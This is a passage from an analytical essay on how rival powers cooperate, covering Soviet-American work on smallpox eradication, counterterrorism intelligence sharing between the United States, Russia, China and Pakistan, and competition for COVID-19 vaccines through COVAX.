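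Some of the Soviet vaccine then turned out to be faulty. This was a common problem in 1967, when Henderson estimated that perhaps 80 percent or more of the vaccine intended for the programme was seriously substandard. But a public complaint would have embarrassed the Soviet Union, the largest supplier. According to an obituary of Henderson, *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication* (2017), Zhdanov invited him to Moscow after a steak dinner at the Hendersons' house, to discuss both the vaccine and the recruitment of Soviet staff. Henderson went in July 1967, worked out quality controls with his Soviet counterparts and helped choose Russian candidates for posts in the programme. The next year he told colleagues in a confidential memorandum that such problems could be "resolved quietly and effectively" with persistence, and that they should not discuss them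 openly.

The only failure Henderson could remember was that the Soviet co-author of the official history refused to let it mention the dissident novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. In the last years of the campaign, staff had encouraged each other with Solzhenitsyn's passage about the "final inch" of any great task.

Much of this account comes from Henderson's recollections, and he liked to describe the programme as a Cold War victory. Manela found evidence of a "more fraught and fragile" relationship in the archives. Even so, Soviet vaccine kept arriving for a decade after the 1968 memorandum.

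### Was smallpox a shared threat?

Neither superpower controlled smallpox, but it is much less clear that the disease could have seriously harmed either one, because both had eliminated it at home before they began to cooperate.

Outbreaks from abroad still worried the United States and the Soviet Union. One traveller from Mexico brought smallpox to New York in 1947, and the city vaccinated 6.3 million people in a month. Air travellers caused several outbreaks in Europe in the 1960s. The Soviet Union was more exposed because it had long land borders with infected countries, which may be one reason it proposed eradication first. But both countries had vaccine, hospitals and largely immune populations, so an imported case was unlikely to become a national disaster.

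In the United States, precautions against smallpox did more harm than the disease. *Lessons and Benefits*, another chapter of the official history, cites a study of 1968, when Americans received about 14 million smallpox vaccinations. More than 8,000 people needed treatment for complications, and nine died. Protection cost about $150 million that year, including lost working time and border checks, which matches Barrett's figure for the annual saving. CSIS gives only $15–20 million a year, perhaps because it leaves out some of these costs. Even at that rate, the United States would have recovered its whole contribution within about two years.

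Smallpox was therefore a grave threat to people in countries such as India and Bangladesh, but only an expensive nuisance to the superpowers. The campaign is weak evidence for MIRI's argument that mortal danger brings rivals together, because neither superpower was in mortal danger. It is better evidence that rivals can complete a long joint task when the task costs them little, helps both and gives neither an advantage over the other. The low stakes also help explain why donors were so slow to pay.

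### Why it worked

Manela finds it paradoxical that the superpowers' competition for influence in poor countries led to what may have been their most successful collaboration. Each wanted to display its science and generosity. Both believed that modern science could transform poor societies, though they disagreed about how to govern those societies afterwards. Once the two governments had approved the programme, their leaders gave it little attention, so mid-level health officials could get on with the work. When the head of the CDC decided to send staff and money to Bangladesh, hardly anyone questioned it.

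Reinhardt emphasises the role of the United States more. In *The Fascinating Puzzlement over Smallpox Eradication*, he describes the campaign as an attempt to improve health and serve American foreign policy by mastering nature. He credits its success to the "internationalist approach of Great Society liberalism", the politics behind Johnson's programmes against poverty and disease at home. That liberalism helps to explain why the Americans joined in 1965, but not why the Soviet Union had already been offering vaccine for seven years, or why American delegates tried to hold down the WHO's budget a year after Johnson's announcement.

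CSIS attributes the cooperation to three factors: the WHO brought the rivals together, eradication served each side's separate interests, and health experts could work largely free of politics. The WHO thus acted as an *intermediary*, a third body through which rivals can cooperate instead of dealing only with each other. Manela agrees that this role mattered, mainly because the WHO could take credit that neither superpower would have conceded to the other. He adds that the WHO was also often an obstacle, because many of its officials disliked the programme and wanted to spend the money on basic health services.

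All three factors are plausible, but they were largely in place by the early 1960s. The WHO existed, both countries were paying to keep smallpox out, and American experts were recommending eradication by 1962. The United States still did not commit until malaria eradication was failing and Johnson needed a cheap success abroad. The factors may have allowed the two countries to cooperate, but they did not determine when cooperation began. Rivalry gave each power a reason to help poor countries, but for several years it also gave the United States a reason to neglect a Soviet idea.

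Bhattacharya and Campani think all these accounts pay too much attention to the superpowers. They criticise Reinhardt for barely mentioning the 1958 decision, and the official history for neglecting most of what happened before 1967. In their view, national governments shaped the campaign and often dictated its terms. Brazil's military rulers, for example, took up eradication after their 1964 coup partly to gain respect abroad. The WHO's regional office still had only a marginal role there, and in 1967 just three of its medical officers and one statistician were allowed to join the campaign. Cohen likewise describes the campaign as a collection of national programmes that solved their own problems in their own ways.

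Henderson came close to agreeing. He told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization (2008) that his staff had served mainly as catalysts and that "the countries themselves" did the job, though he also said no single country could have done it. The affected countries paid about two-thirds of the cost and supplied nearly all the workers, which supports his view of their role.

It is harder to say whether the campaign needed both superpowers. Manela believes it could hardly have started without American funds and Soviet vaccine, and in 1967 no other country could make vaccine on anything like the Soviet scale. But the sums were small, and richer countries could have paid to build more factories if Moscow had refused. Sweden did contribute when the campaign in India needed more money. Without one of the superpowers, eradication would probably have taken longer, and a delay could have ended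 the programme, because most governments found it hard to support for more than about six years.

### The weapons programme and the remaining virus

While the Soviet Union was helping to eradicate smallpox, it was secretly developing the virus as a weapon. Manela mentions this in a single sentence, citing a memoir by Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme, and a history by Jonathan Tucker.

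Whether this was defection is debatable. The Soviet Union gave the vaccine it had promised, and the joint campaign achieved its aim. But that success led other countries to stop vaccinating, so their people gradually lost protection against a virus that Soviet scientists were still preparing for war. If Soviet leaders meant to exploit this, they were using the joint effort to gain an advantage over their partners. The campaign would not have exposed them, because its inspectors were looking for sick people in formerly infected countries, not for weapons laboratories in the Soviet Union.

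Cooperation on smallpox did not improve relations more widely either. By the time the World Health Assembly celebrated eradication in May 1980, Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan and détente had collapsed. Hotez argues, however, that joint vaccine work helped both science and diplomacy.

The virus still exists. By 1984 governments had reduced the laboratories known to hold it to two, the CDC in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow, both under WHO supervision. In 1986 a WHO committee decided that these stocks should be destroyed once scientists had recorded the virus's genetic code. Russian and American teams recorded it in the early 1990s and later worked together on another strain. In 1994 Russia moved its collection to Vector, the Siberian research centre that Sandakhchiev directed, and he argued publicly against destroying the stocks. In 2014 Americans found forgotten samples of smallpox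 in a government storage facility in Maryland. Both countries still had their stocks in 2017.

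## Sharing counterterrorism intelligence after 2001

Unlike the smallpox campaign, which needed very few secrets, preventing terrorist attacks depends almost entirely on them. A government usually learns of a plot by tapping a telephone or recruiting an informer, and it may be using the same methods against the government it wants to warn.

After al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001, American officials started working with many governments they distrusted. They soon had partners in more than 100 countries, according to *Intelligence Liaison and Counterterrorism* (2017) by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman. In 2005 a senior official testified that foreign services had helped with virtually every capture or killing of a suspected terrorist outside Iraq. Byman calls this a "staggering claim" but explains that the help was so valuable because local services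 speak the languages, can arrest people, and have far more staff. In 2010 the American embassy in Cairo had just under 400 employees, while Egypt's domestic security services had at least 300,000.

Most of these partners were weaker states that wanted American money or protection. Russia and China needed neither, and they and the United States spied on each other constantly.

### From warnings to open databases

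States can share intelligence in several ways. Each row of the table generally exposes more of the sender's secrets than the row above it.

| What the sender provides | What the partner may learn about the sender |
|---|---|
| A specific warning, such as a name, place or date | That it has a source close to the plot |
| A finished report with the sources removed | What its analysts know and how they reason |
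| A joint operation | How its officers and equipment work in practice |
| An open database | Its raw material, including much that the partner never asked for |

The order is only approximate, because a very precise warning can reveal more than a bland report. Officials and experts told The Washington Post that the United States rarely tells an adversary which building terrorists plan to attack, since this may show how it found out.

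Removing the source from intelligence protects the sender, as when Churchill sent Stalin disguised summaries of German messages, but it also makes the intelligence harder to believe. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025) draws on more than 35 interviews with officials and experts. One former intelligence official said that raw material lets agencies "check each other's homework". A partner that gets only the conclusion has to trust the sender or find its own evidence.

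Governments also prefer to share intelligence in pairs rather than in larger groups. Byman cites the scholar Jennifer Sims, who argues that the least trusted member of a group generally determines the quality of the intelligence the group shares.

Intelligence on terrorism was in one respect easy to share. Al-Qaeda and similar groups had little chance of placing a spy inside an American or allied service, so a secret sent to a partner was less likely to reach the enemy than during the Cold War. But this gave little reassurance when the partner was itself a rival.

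### Why partners withhold or distort

In *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh describes how each side can cheat. A sender can invent or alter intelligence to influence the recipient's actions, withhold facts that might lead the recipient to act against the sender's interests, or exaggerate how good its sources are. A recipient can pass the intelligence to a third country, on purpose or because it unknowingly employs a spy.

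Secrecy makes cheating hard to detect, since neither side knows what the other has. Secrecy also makes it hard to punish, because a government that publicly accuses its partner may have to reveal what they were sharing.

Byman found such suspicions even between allies. Some South Koreans claim that American officials, wanting to keep Seoul afraid of the North, told them North Korea had sold nuclear material to Libya when the officials knew the seller was Pakistan. South Korea could not easily check what the Americans told it, because it got 85 percent of its intercepts and imagery of North Korea from the United States, according to a 2016 study. Worry about being misled contributed to its decision to build its own listening systems.

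The United States has also passed on a partner's secrets. In May 2017 President Donald Trump reportedly gave Russia's foreign minister sensitive Israeli intelligence on terrorism that Washington had not shared even with its closest allies. Byman wrote at the time that this could be disastrous for American counterterrorism. By 2025 he was less worried, noting that after almost all such leaks the partners soon resumed cooperating.

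Walsh lists five precautions. States can limit sharing to topics where their interests closely align, and they can specify exactly what they will share. They can also monitor the partner's service, threaten to cut off benefits if the partner cheats, or help to reorganise the service. The last three work best when one state accepts some supervision by the other, which Walsh calls *hierarchy*. In the early Cold War, for example, the United States paid for much of West Germany's new intelligence service, set its priorities and obtained the names of its staff.

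Russia and China would never have accepted such terms from the United States, but they could still agree to share intelligence on a few topics of common interest. Walsh's theory therefore implies that their cooperation with Washington should be narrow. Webb, who reviewed a later book by Walsh for a CIA journal, notes that Walsh emphasizes states' interests rather than trust alone.

### Russian help in Afghanistan

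In the autumn of 2001, American and Russian interests were unusually close. The Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, sheltered al-Qaeda. They had also recognised the separatist government of Chechnya, where Russia was fighting its second war in a decade. Moscow had spent years arming the Taliban's Afghan opponents, the Northern Alliance.

On 24 September President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would share intelligence, open its airspace to humanitarian flights and send the Northern Alliance more weapons. He also accepted American bases in Central Asia, which had been part of the Soviet Union ten years earlier. Russia knew Afghanistan well from the Soviet war there in the 1980s and had contacts with Afghan commanders that the Americans needed quickly.

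Putin gave up little by helping, because the United States was about to overthrow the Taliban, an enemy that Russia had been unable to defeat by backing the Northern Alliance. He also wanted Western governments to see Chechnya as part of the same war, but only partly succeeded. After Chechen militants seized a Moscow theatre in October 2002, the State Department listed three Chechen groups as terrorist organisations. But in 2004 the United States gave asylum to Ilyas Akhmadov, the separatists' foreign minister, whom Russia considered a terrorist.

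Russia also grew less willing to have American troops nearby. In 2005 it joined China and several Central Asian states in asking the United States to set a date for leaving its bases in the region. But it still helped in some ways, and for several years from 2009 it let NATO send supplies to Afghanistan across its territory.

### The tip about Tamerlan Tsarnaev

On 15 April 2013 Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, brothers from an ethnic Chechen family, set off bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than two hundred. Russia had warned the United States about Tamerlan two years earlier.

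The Inspectors General of the CIA and other American agencies (2014) reported that in March 2011 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, sent the FBI's Moscow office a memorandum about Tamerlan and his mother. It described both as followers of radical Islam and said that he was preparing to join underground groups in Dagestan and Chechnya. It gave two possible birth dates for him, both wrong.

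An FBI agent in Boston searched databases, visited Tsarnaev's former college and interviewed him and his parents, but did not ask about his plans to travel. The FBI closed the case in June after finding no link to terrorism. It wrote to the FSB in August and October asking for more information, but the inspectors general found no record of a reply to either letter. In September the FSB sent the CIA essentially the same information it had given the FBI. American officials then put Tsarnaev on a watchlist with the wrong dates of birth.

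In January 2012 he flew to Russia, as the FSB had predicted, and stayed for six months. Border officers at the airport in New York considered him a low priority and did not question him. The FBI did not reopen the case. Its representative in Moscow told investigators that the trip was "huge" and that he had never heard about it.

Russia had more information than it first sent. Days after the bombing, it gave the United States details of phone calls it had secretly recorded in 2011, according to WBUR's *Russia Caught Bomb Suspect On Wiretap* (2013). In one, Tsarnaev vaguely discussed jihad with his mother. In another, she spoke to someone in southern Russia whom the FBI was investigating in an unrelated case.

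Officials blacked out the section headed "January 2011 Communications" in the published summary of the inspectors general's findings. But The Moscow Times' *Russia Withheld Information on Boston Marathon Bombing Suspect, Report Says* (2014) cites a New York Times account written before the review was released. According to that account, Russia had declined several FBI requests, and the information it withheld would probably have led to closer scrutiny of Tsarnaev.

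The FSB therefore withheld help that the FBI needed and had asked for, which makes this a case of defection. It may have had reasons other than harming the United States. Sharing the recordings would have revealed whose calls it could intercept, and its officers may have thought the conversations too vague to matter. The FSB had also written the memorandum mainly to get help with a danger to Russia, since it wanted to know whether Tsarnaev was coming. David Rubincam, the FBI's representative in Moscow from May 2011, told WBUR (2014) that Russia was inconsistent in how much it shared about terrorism.

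The Americans also missed chances. The inspectors general thought that Tsarnaev's trip should have led to further investigation, regardless of what Russia withheld. But they wrote that it was "impossible to know" what would have happened if the FBI had made different judgments.

### A joint centre for Syria

By 2016 Russia and the United States were both bombing targets in Syria. Russia was defending President Bashar al-Assad, while the United States was supporting some of the rebels fighting him. Both said they were fighting Islamic State (ISIS) and Jabhat al-Nusra, al-Qaeda's branch in Syria.

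In July Secretary of State John Kerry took a plan to Moscow for a joint centre in Amman, Jordan, where American and Russian officers would exchange intelligence and coordinate air strikes. Each country would keep its own headquarters, and the two would share a coordination office. Kerry said the steps agreed in Moscow "are not based on trust", according to EA WorldView.

The deal the two governments reached on 9 September called the separation of moderate rebels from Nusra "a key priority", according to the Associated Press' *Text of Syria cease-fire deal*. This was hard to do in practice because Nusra had some of the strongest fighters in the opposition, and other rebels often fought alongside it. If they moved away, they risked losing territory to Assad, and if they stayed, Russia could bomb them as terrorists.

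Each side thought the other would exploit this. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, had warned that the original plan contained "gaping loopholes" and urged Kerry to restrict Russian strikes to groups the United Nations had listed as terrorists. Ammon News reports that Moscow accused Washington of failing to separate the moderates as promised and of "flirting and conniving with terrorists".

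The centre never opened. The deal required seven days of ceasefire and aid deliveries before the centre could start work (WTKR, 2016). On the fifth day of the truce, American-led coalition aircraft killed dozens of Syrian soldiers, apparently by mistake. Two days later an air attack destroyed a United Nations aid convoy near Aleppo. The United States blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. On 3 October the State Department suspended the talks and withdrew the staff it had sent to help set up the centre (PBS, *State Department suspends contacts with Russia over Syria*, 2016).

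The U.S. and Russian militaries kept one channel open to prevent accidents between their aircraft, according to Interfax's *U.S. announces suspension of cooperation with Russia on Syrian truce* (2016). Officers could do this without agreeing on whom to bomb, and neither side wanted a collision.

### Two plots in St Petersburg

A little over a year later, Putin called Trump to thank him for a CIA warning about a plan to bomb Kazan Cathedral and other crowded places in St Petersburg. According to the Kremlin's *Telephone conversation with U.S. President Donald Trump*, the information was enough to find and arrest the plotters. The White House said Russia had caught them just before an attack that could have killed many people (Hürriyet Daily News, *Putin thanks Trump for CIA tip over bomb plot*).

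In December 2019 the FSB detained two Russians and said they had planned to attack the same cathedral and a shopping centre over the New Year holiday. It credited its "American partners" with the tip, and Putin thanked Trump again, according to The Day's *Putin thanks Trump for information that helped foil terrorist plot in Russia*. Associated Press (2020) reports that, at a meeting with FSB officials two months later, Putin praised the FBI for its "professional solidarity in countering the common threat" and promised to respond in kind.

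Relations were poor throughout these years. The United States was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election, and each country had expelled many of the other's diplomats. Their intelligence officials still met. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, visited Washington in January 2018 although he was under US sanctions. Mike Pompeo, then the CIA's director, defended such meetings as a way to keep Americans safe.

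Nobody outside the two governments can check how close either plot was to succeeding, and both presidents had reasons to publicize a success. Still, a security service gains little prestige by admitting that foreigners found terrorists in its country, so the FSB's public thanks make the accounts more credible. The accounts also show Russia acting on American intelligence when its president had no political reason to dismiss it.

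### The warning about Crocus City Hall

On 22 March 2024 gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue just outside Moscow. Islamic State claimed responsibility. American officials had warned Russia roughly two weeks earlier, while the two countries were on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine.

American officials were following a policy known as the "duty to warn". A 2015 directive requires American intelligence agencies that learn of a plan to kill, kidnap or seriously injure people to warn the intended victims, including foreigners. The agencies may stay silent if a warning would endanger their sources. In this case Americans living in Moscow were also at risk, and the embassy publicly told them to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for 48 hours.

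The private warning was more detailed. The New York Times' *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024) reports that the CIA's station in Moscow told Russian officials the plotters belonged to ISIS-K, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan. Unnamed American officials told The Washington Post that the warning also identified Crocus City Hall as a potential target. In *On the Terrorist Attack at the Crocus City Hall in Moscow* (2024), Katherine Brucker, an American diplomat, said only that the warning accurately identified the threat to concerts in the city.

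Naryshkin replied that the information was "too general" to let Russia fully identify the attackers. This does not necessarily contradict the American account, because the United States could have named the right building without identifying the gunmen. But guards and police could have protected the building without knowing who the attackers were.

At first Russian officials seem to have taken the warning seriously. One American official said it also mentioned a plan to attack a synagogue, and the day after the warning the FSB announced it had stopped an Islamic State attack on a synagogue in Moscow. A teenager who worked in the Crocus cloakroom said managers had told staff what to do in an attack and security checks had become stricter.

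The public alert covered the next 48 hours, but the attack came about two weeks after it was issued. Some American officials thought the Russians had relaxed when nothing happened. Specialised police reportedly took more than an hour to arrive, then waited another half hour before going in.

Three days before the attack, Putin told senior FSB officers that the Western warnings were "outright blackmail" and an attempt to "intimidate and destabilize our society". He said their most important work was in Ukraine. His suspicion had some basis, since the embassy had issued its alert just over a week before a presidential election, and a hostile government might well want to frighten voters. Russia could not test that idea without seeing the American sources. But even a suspicious government had good reason to keep the guards in place, because extra policing after a false warning would be a small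 burden compared with the many deaths that could result from ignoring a true one.

Afterwards Putin tried to blame Ukraine. The warning had helped Russia little and had not made its leaders any friendlier.

American officials had given Iran a similar warning that January, telling Tehran that Islamic State was planning attacks in the country, according to The Washington Post, which credits The Wall Street Journal with the original report. Two suicide bombers then killed at least 95 people in Kerman, where thousands of mourners were marking the anniversary of the 2020 American drone strike that killed General Qasem Soleimani. American officials thought their information had been specific enough that Iran might have been able to prevent the bombing. Before Islamic State claimed responsibility, some Iranian officials blamed Israel and the United States.

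### Who counts as a terrorist

Nearly every government says it opposes terrorism, but the members of the United Nations have never agreed on a comprehensive legal definition. After the 2001 attacks, the Security Council ordered all states to suppress terrorism without defining it. The lack of a definition made the order easier to accept, and also let each government label its own enemies as terrorists.

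Brookings' *Necessary crooks and thugs*, summarising another article by Byman, notes that Russia and many other countries label political opponents as terrorists to discredit them. Russia's list of terrorist organisations has also left out some groups that the United States considers dangerous, including Hamas and Hezbollah.

China used counterterrorism cooperation after 2001 to seek support against Uyghur separatists in Xinjiang, its far western region. In August 2002 the United States announced that it had listed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM), a small group of Uyghur militants, as a terrorist organization, and the United Nations soon did the same. China had blamed separatists in general for more than 200 attacks and 162 deaths since 1990. American officials attributed all of these attacks and deaths to ETIM, which made the group look much larger than many scholars believed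 it was. Critics suspected that Washington had listed the group in exchange for Chinese restraint over the coming war in Iraq.

Even then, American cooperation had limits. The United States let Chinese officials question Uyghurs imprisoned at Guantánamo Bay, but refused to send any of the 22 men to China, fearing they would be mistreated there. It took until 2013 to find other countries that would accept them all.

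By 2018 China was holding perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps that it defended as a measure against extremism. In 2020 the State Department removed ETIM from an American terrorist list, saying that for more than a decade there had been no credible evidence that the group still existed. China protested, pointing to Uyghur militants fighting in Syria under another name. The American decisions to list ETIM and later to remove it both suited the politics of the time, so they are poor evidence of how dangerous the group was when each was made.

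The United States and China had shared much more sensitive material during the Cold War. Walsh mentions that they exchanged raw signals intelligence about the Soviet Union, some of it from listening posts in Xinjiang. Neither country doubted who the Soviets were or where their missiles stood, but they could not agree that the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM), their supposed common enemy, existed.

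Governments also change their minds about who is a terrorist. Nusra, which Washington and Moscow had planned to bomb together in 2016, broke with al-Qaeda and became the core of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham. That group overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the United States took it off its terrorist list the following July. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, now uses the group as an example of cooperation with a complicated partner. Russia suspended its ban on the Taliban in April 2025 and recognised their government in July. ISIS-K is the Taliban's enemy, and Brucker had cited Moscow's ties with the Taliban as a probable reason for the Crocus attack.

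### Keeping Pakistan in the dark

Pakistan was officially an American ally, but the two countries disagreed about which militants to fight. Pakistan's security services helped capture senior members of al-Qaeda, including Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the 2001 attacks. They also supported other armed groups that were useful against India or in Afghanistan.

The United States tried both paying Pakistan and threatening to cut off the money. A contributor to the Texas National Security Review concludes that this brought narrow results where the two countries' interests overlapped, such as against al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban, but did not change Pakistan's overall strategy. Byman adds that American money can give a partner a reason not to defeat the terrorists completely, because the aid may end once they are gone.

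On 2 May 2011 American special forces flew from Afghanistan to Abbottabad, a Pakistani garrison town, and killed Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. The United States did not tell Pakistan beforehand. Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, later said that officials had ruled out a joint operation because the Pakistanis might alert the targets. No public evidence shows that Pakistan's leaders knew where bin Laden was, but a single sympathetic officer could have warned him in time to escape.

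A leak does much less damage when the aim is to stop an attack. If someone in the FSB had told the Crocus plotters about the American warning, they might have called off the attack, which would have been a partial success. The United States could therefore risk a leak from a Russian government it distrusted, though it would not take that risk with a nominal ally.

The raid humiliated Pakistan, which sent home many American military trainers. Washington withheld about $800 million in aid, but neither government cut off the other completely. In early 2025 Pakistan used CIA intelligence to arrest Mohammad Sharifullah, an ISIS-K member whom the United States accused of helping to plan the 2021 Kabul airport bombing. According to an FBI affidavit, he admitted sending the men who attacked Crocus City Hall instructions on using rifles.

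### How allies share more

The deepest sharing takes place in the Five Eyes, a partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that grew out of the Second World War. Its members split up intelligence collection by region, run listening stations together and have reportedly agreed not to spy on each other. A senior British official told Byman that officials in London and Washington "seldom know which country generated" a piece of signals intelligence.

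Walsh attributes this openness partly to interests and partly to rules that let the members check each other's security. American officials kept the arrangement after learning that Soviet agents had been working inside the British government, because they knew Soviet agents had penetrated their own government too.

The United States can also help partners who get on badly with each other. In 2010 Saudi Arabia discovered that al-Qaeda had hidden bombs in packages on two cargo planes bound for the United States. Authorities in Dubai and Britain stopped the flights and found the bombs, while American officials coordinated the countries involved. Nobody could act as an intermediary as easily between the United States and Russia.

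Allies also disagree about who is a terrorist. In 2025 the Trump administration listed several drug gangs as terrorist organisations and began attacking boats it said belonged to them. Britain reportedly stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered the strikes illegal. Washington Monthly (2025) called such suspensions between democracies "an own goal". Britain still shared other intelligence with the United States, which suggests a dispute over one target does less damage when the partners share many others.

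### Why the warnings lasted

The sharing of specific warnings continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, interfered in the American election and invaded Ukraine in 2022. Brucker said that the United States had given Russia many warnings between September 2023 and the Crocus attack. No more ambitious form of cooperation lasted nearly as long. Help over Afghanistan shrank as the two countries' aims diverged, and the joint centre in Syria never opened.

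A country gives up little by sending a warning, and the two sides need to agree only that a particular attack should not happen. The Syrian centre required Russia and the United States to agree on a list of enemies, and it required a ceasefire among forces that neither fully controlled. Each country's officers there would also have seen how the other chose its targets, while the two were supporting opposite sides in the war.

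The warnings lasted partly because they hardly depended on the rival's behaviour. Brucker said that Washington would alert other governments "regardless of our relationship". Putin twice promised to return the favour, but apart from the Tsarnaev memorandum there are few public examples of Russia warning the United States, though others may remain secret. In March 2025 Naryshkin spoke to the new CIA director, John Ratcliffe, and Naryshkin's service announced that the two had agreed to stay in regular contact.

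## Competition for COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in early 2021, so one country could use a dose only if another went without. A warning about a terrorist attack, by contrast, can protect Russians without making any American less safe. COVID-19 was also a far more serious danger to the rival powers than smallpox had been. It killed more than a million Americans and swept through China in the winter of 2022–23.

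Vaccine makers first needed the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus, which was easy to share. A team led by the Shanghai virologist Zhang Yongzhen published it in January 2020. Every laboratory in the world could use it at the same time, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Chinese authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after he published.

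### Buying vaccines before they existed

In mid-2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work, so rich governments ordered several at once through advance purchase agreements, which committed money to manufacturers before their trials had finished. Rich governments had done the same during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when their orders took up nearly all the world's vaccine manufacturing capacity.

Pushkaran, Chattu and Narayanan (2024), in *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*, compared vaccine purchases by the G20, a group of large economies, with those by the African Union. By December 2020 the G20 countries had bought enough vaccine for 90 percent of their people, and a year later they had enough to cover everyone twice. The African Union's members had bought enough for 19 percent. Canada had ordered four and a half times what it needed. Price contributed to the gap, since vaccinating a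 fifth of the population would have taken 5.5 percent of annual health spending in the African Union but only 0.7 percent in the G20.

Governments also bargained over whose doses would come first, since a large order helped little if it arrived late. In January 2021 AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish company, told the European Union that it would deliver far fewer doses than planned that quarter. Its chief executive said that Britain had signed earlier and had insisted that British factories supply Britain first. The EU responded by requiring companies to get permission to export vaccines, and in March Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia. The United States never formally banned exports, but it used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make suppliers fill American orders before anyone else's.

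Britain, Italy and Australia were not rivals, and none of them expected to fight another. The United States and China were rivals, but they hardly competed for doses because each had its own vaccines. Hoarding in 2021 is therefore better evidence of how scarcity affects governments than of how rivalry does.

### How COVAX fell behind

COVAX, which began in April 2020, offered countries an alternative to competing for vaccines. The four bodies that ran it were the WHO, Gavi (an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries), CEPI (which funds vaccine research) and UNICEF (the United Nations children's agency). Rich and poor countries would together buy doses from many manufacturers. COVAX would then divide the doses in proportion to population until every country had enough for about 20 percent of its people, roughly the share at highest risk. Rich countries would pay for their own doses,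 and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries.

COVAX offered rich countries a kind of insurance in case the vaccines they had chosen failed. A government that already had contracts with five or six companies had little need for more insurance.

For *Public Health and Political Corporate Social Responsibility* (2023), Scholz, Smith and colleagues interviewed 21 people from companies, aid agencies and the bodies that ran or funded COVAX. All of them mentioned direct deals between governments and manufacturers, which emerged as the main obstacle for COVAX. Governments and COVAX both started talking to companies in May 2020, but COVAX did not have the money it needed until September. Companies could also earn much more by selling directly to rich countries. Pfizer, whose vaccine was the first to succeed in a large trial, did not sign with COVAX until late January 2021, and then for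 only 40 million doses.

COVAX still ended 2020 with pledges of nearly two billion doses, as many as it hoped to deliver in 2021. But it relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. American priority orders had already made some of the institute's raw materials harder to get. Then a huge wave of infections hit India, and from April the government stopped nearly all vaccine exports. The Serum Institute did not resume shipments to COVAX until November.

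Gavi (2023) concedes that the doses India kept did a great deal of good, since the country's vaccination campaign helped to avert an estimated 3.6 million deaths in 2021 and used the Serum Institute's product for more than 80 percent of vaccinations. India was also one of the 92 countries that COVAX had promised to help. The export halt was a disaster for African countries that had no other supplier, but India was using the vaccine during an emergency, while Canada had ordered far more than it could use.

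COVAX had planned to send out 237 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine by the end of May 2021. The table shows what it delivered, counting all vaccines.

| Date | Doses delivered | Original goal |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 83 million | |
| End of 2021 | 957 million | 2 billion |
| of which to the 92 poorer countries | 833 million | 950 million |
| End of 2022 | 1.9 billion | |
| End of 2023 | Almost 2 billion | |

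COVAX delivered less than half its goal for 2021, mostly because rich countries took few of the doses set aside for them. The 92 poorer countries got 88 percent of the doses planned for them, but late. The first 83 million doses were less than a tenth of the year's total, and the rest arrived after many of these countries had already been through severe waves of infection.

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) gives the share of people who had completed their first course of vaccine by 8 December 2021, a year after the first vaccination outside a trial. The figures exclude China.

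| Income group | Fully vaccinated |
|---|---|
| High-income countries | 68.8% |
| Upper-middle-income countries | 50.1% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 29.8% |
| Low-income countries | 3.6% |

By 2022 the world had more vaccine than it could use, but the gap in vaccination between rich and poor countries did not close. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), an independent study commissioned by the four bodies behind COVAX, found that by the end of 2023 low-income countries had given a first dose to only 36 percent of their people. In those countries, 39 percent of older people, who were in the most danger, had completed a first course, compared with 95 percent in high-income countries.

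The evaluators also blame problems other than the 2021 shortage. The first vaccines arrived before the money for refrigerators, transport and staff. An official in Côte d'Ivoire told the evaluators that some doses came a month before expiring. Many health services had only ever vaccinated children and did not know how to reach adults. By the time supplies were reliable, fewer people wanted the vaccine.

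RTI International nevertheless considers COVAX a major achievement, though one that fell short of its goal of equal access. COVAX supplied 74 percent of the doses that low-income countries received. The governments that outbid COVAX also provided most of its funding, and in 2022 they gave it so many surplus doses that it had to renegotiate its own orders.

### How many people died as a result

Two studies estimate how many more people would have lived if countries had shared the same number of doses equally.

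Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, simulated the pandemic in 152 countries. They fitted their model to actual infections and deaths, then reran it with every country receiving doses in proportion to its population and vaccinating its oldest people first. In the simulation, full sharing reduced deaths by 1.3 million, or about 13 percent, by the end of 2021. Deaths fell by 39 percent in low-income countries but rose by 22 percent in high-income ones, which had given up some of their early doses.

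In another version of the simulation, rich countries that shared their vaccine also kept restrictions such as social distancing for longer. The fall in deaths was almost three times as large, partly because there were so few infections that the Delta variant never appeared. Delta's absence is hard to accept, because scientists later traced the variant to samples taken in India in October 2020, before any country had begun mass vaccination. The figure of 1.3 million is more reliable because it does not depend on longer restrictions.

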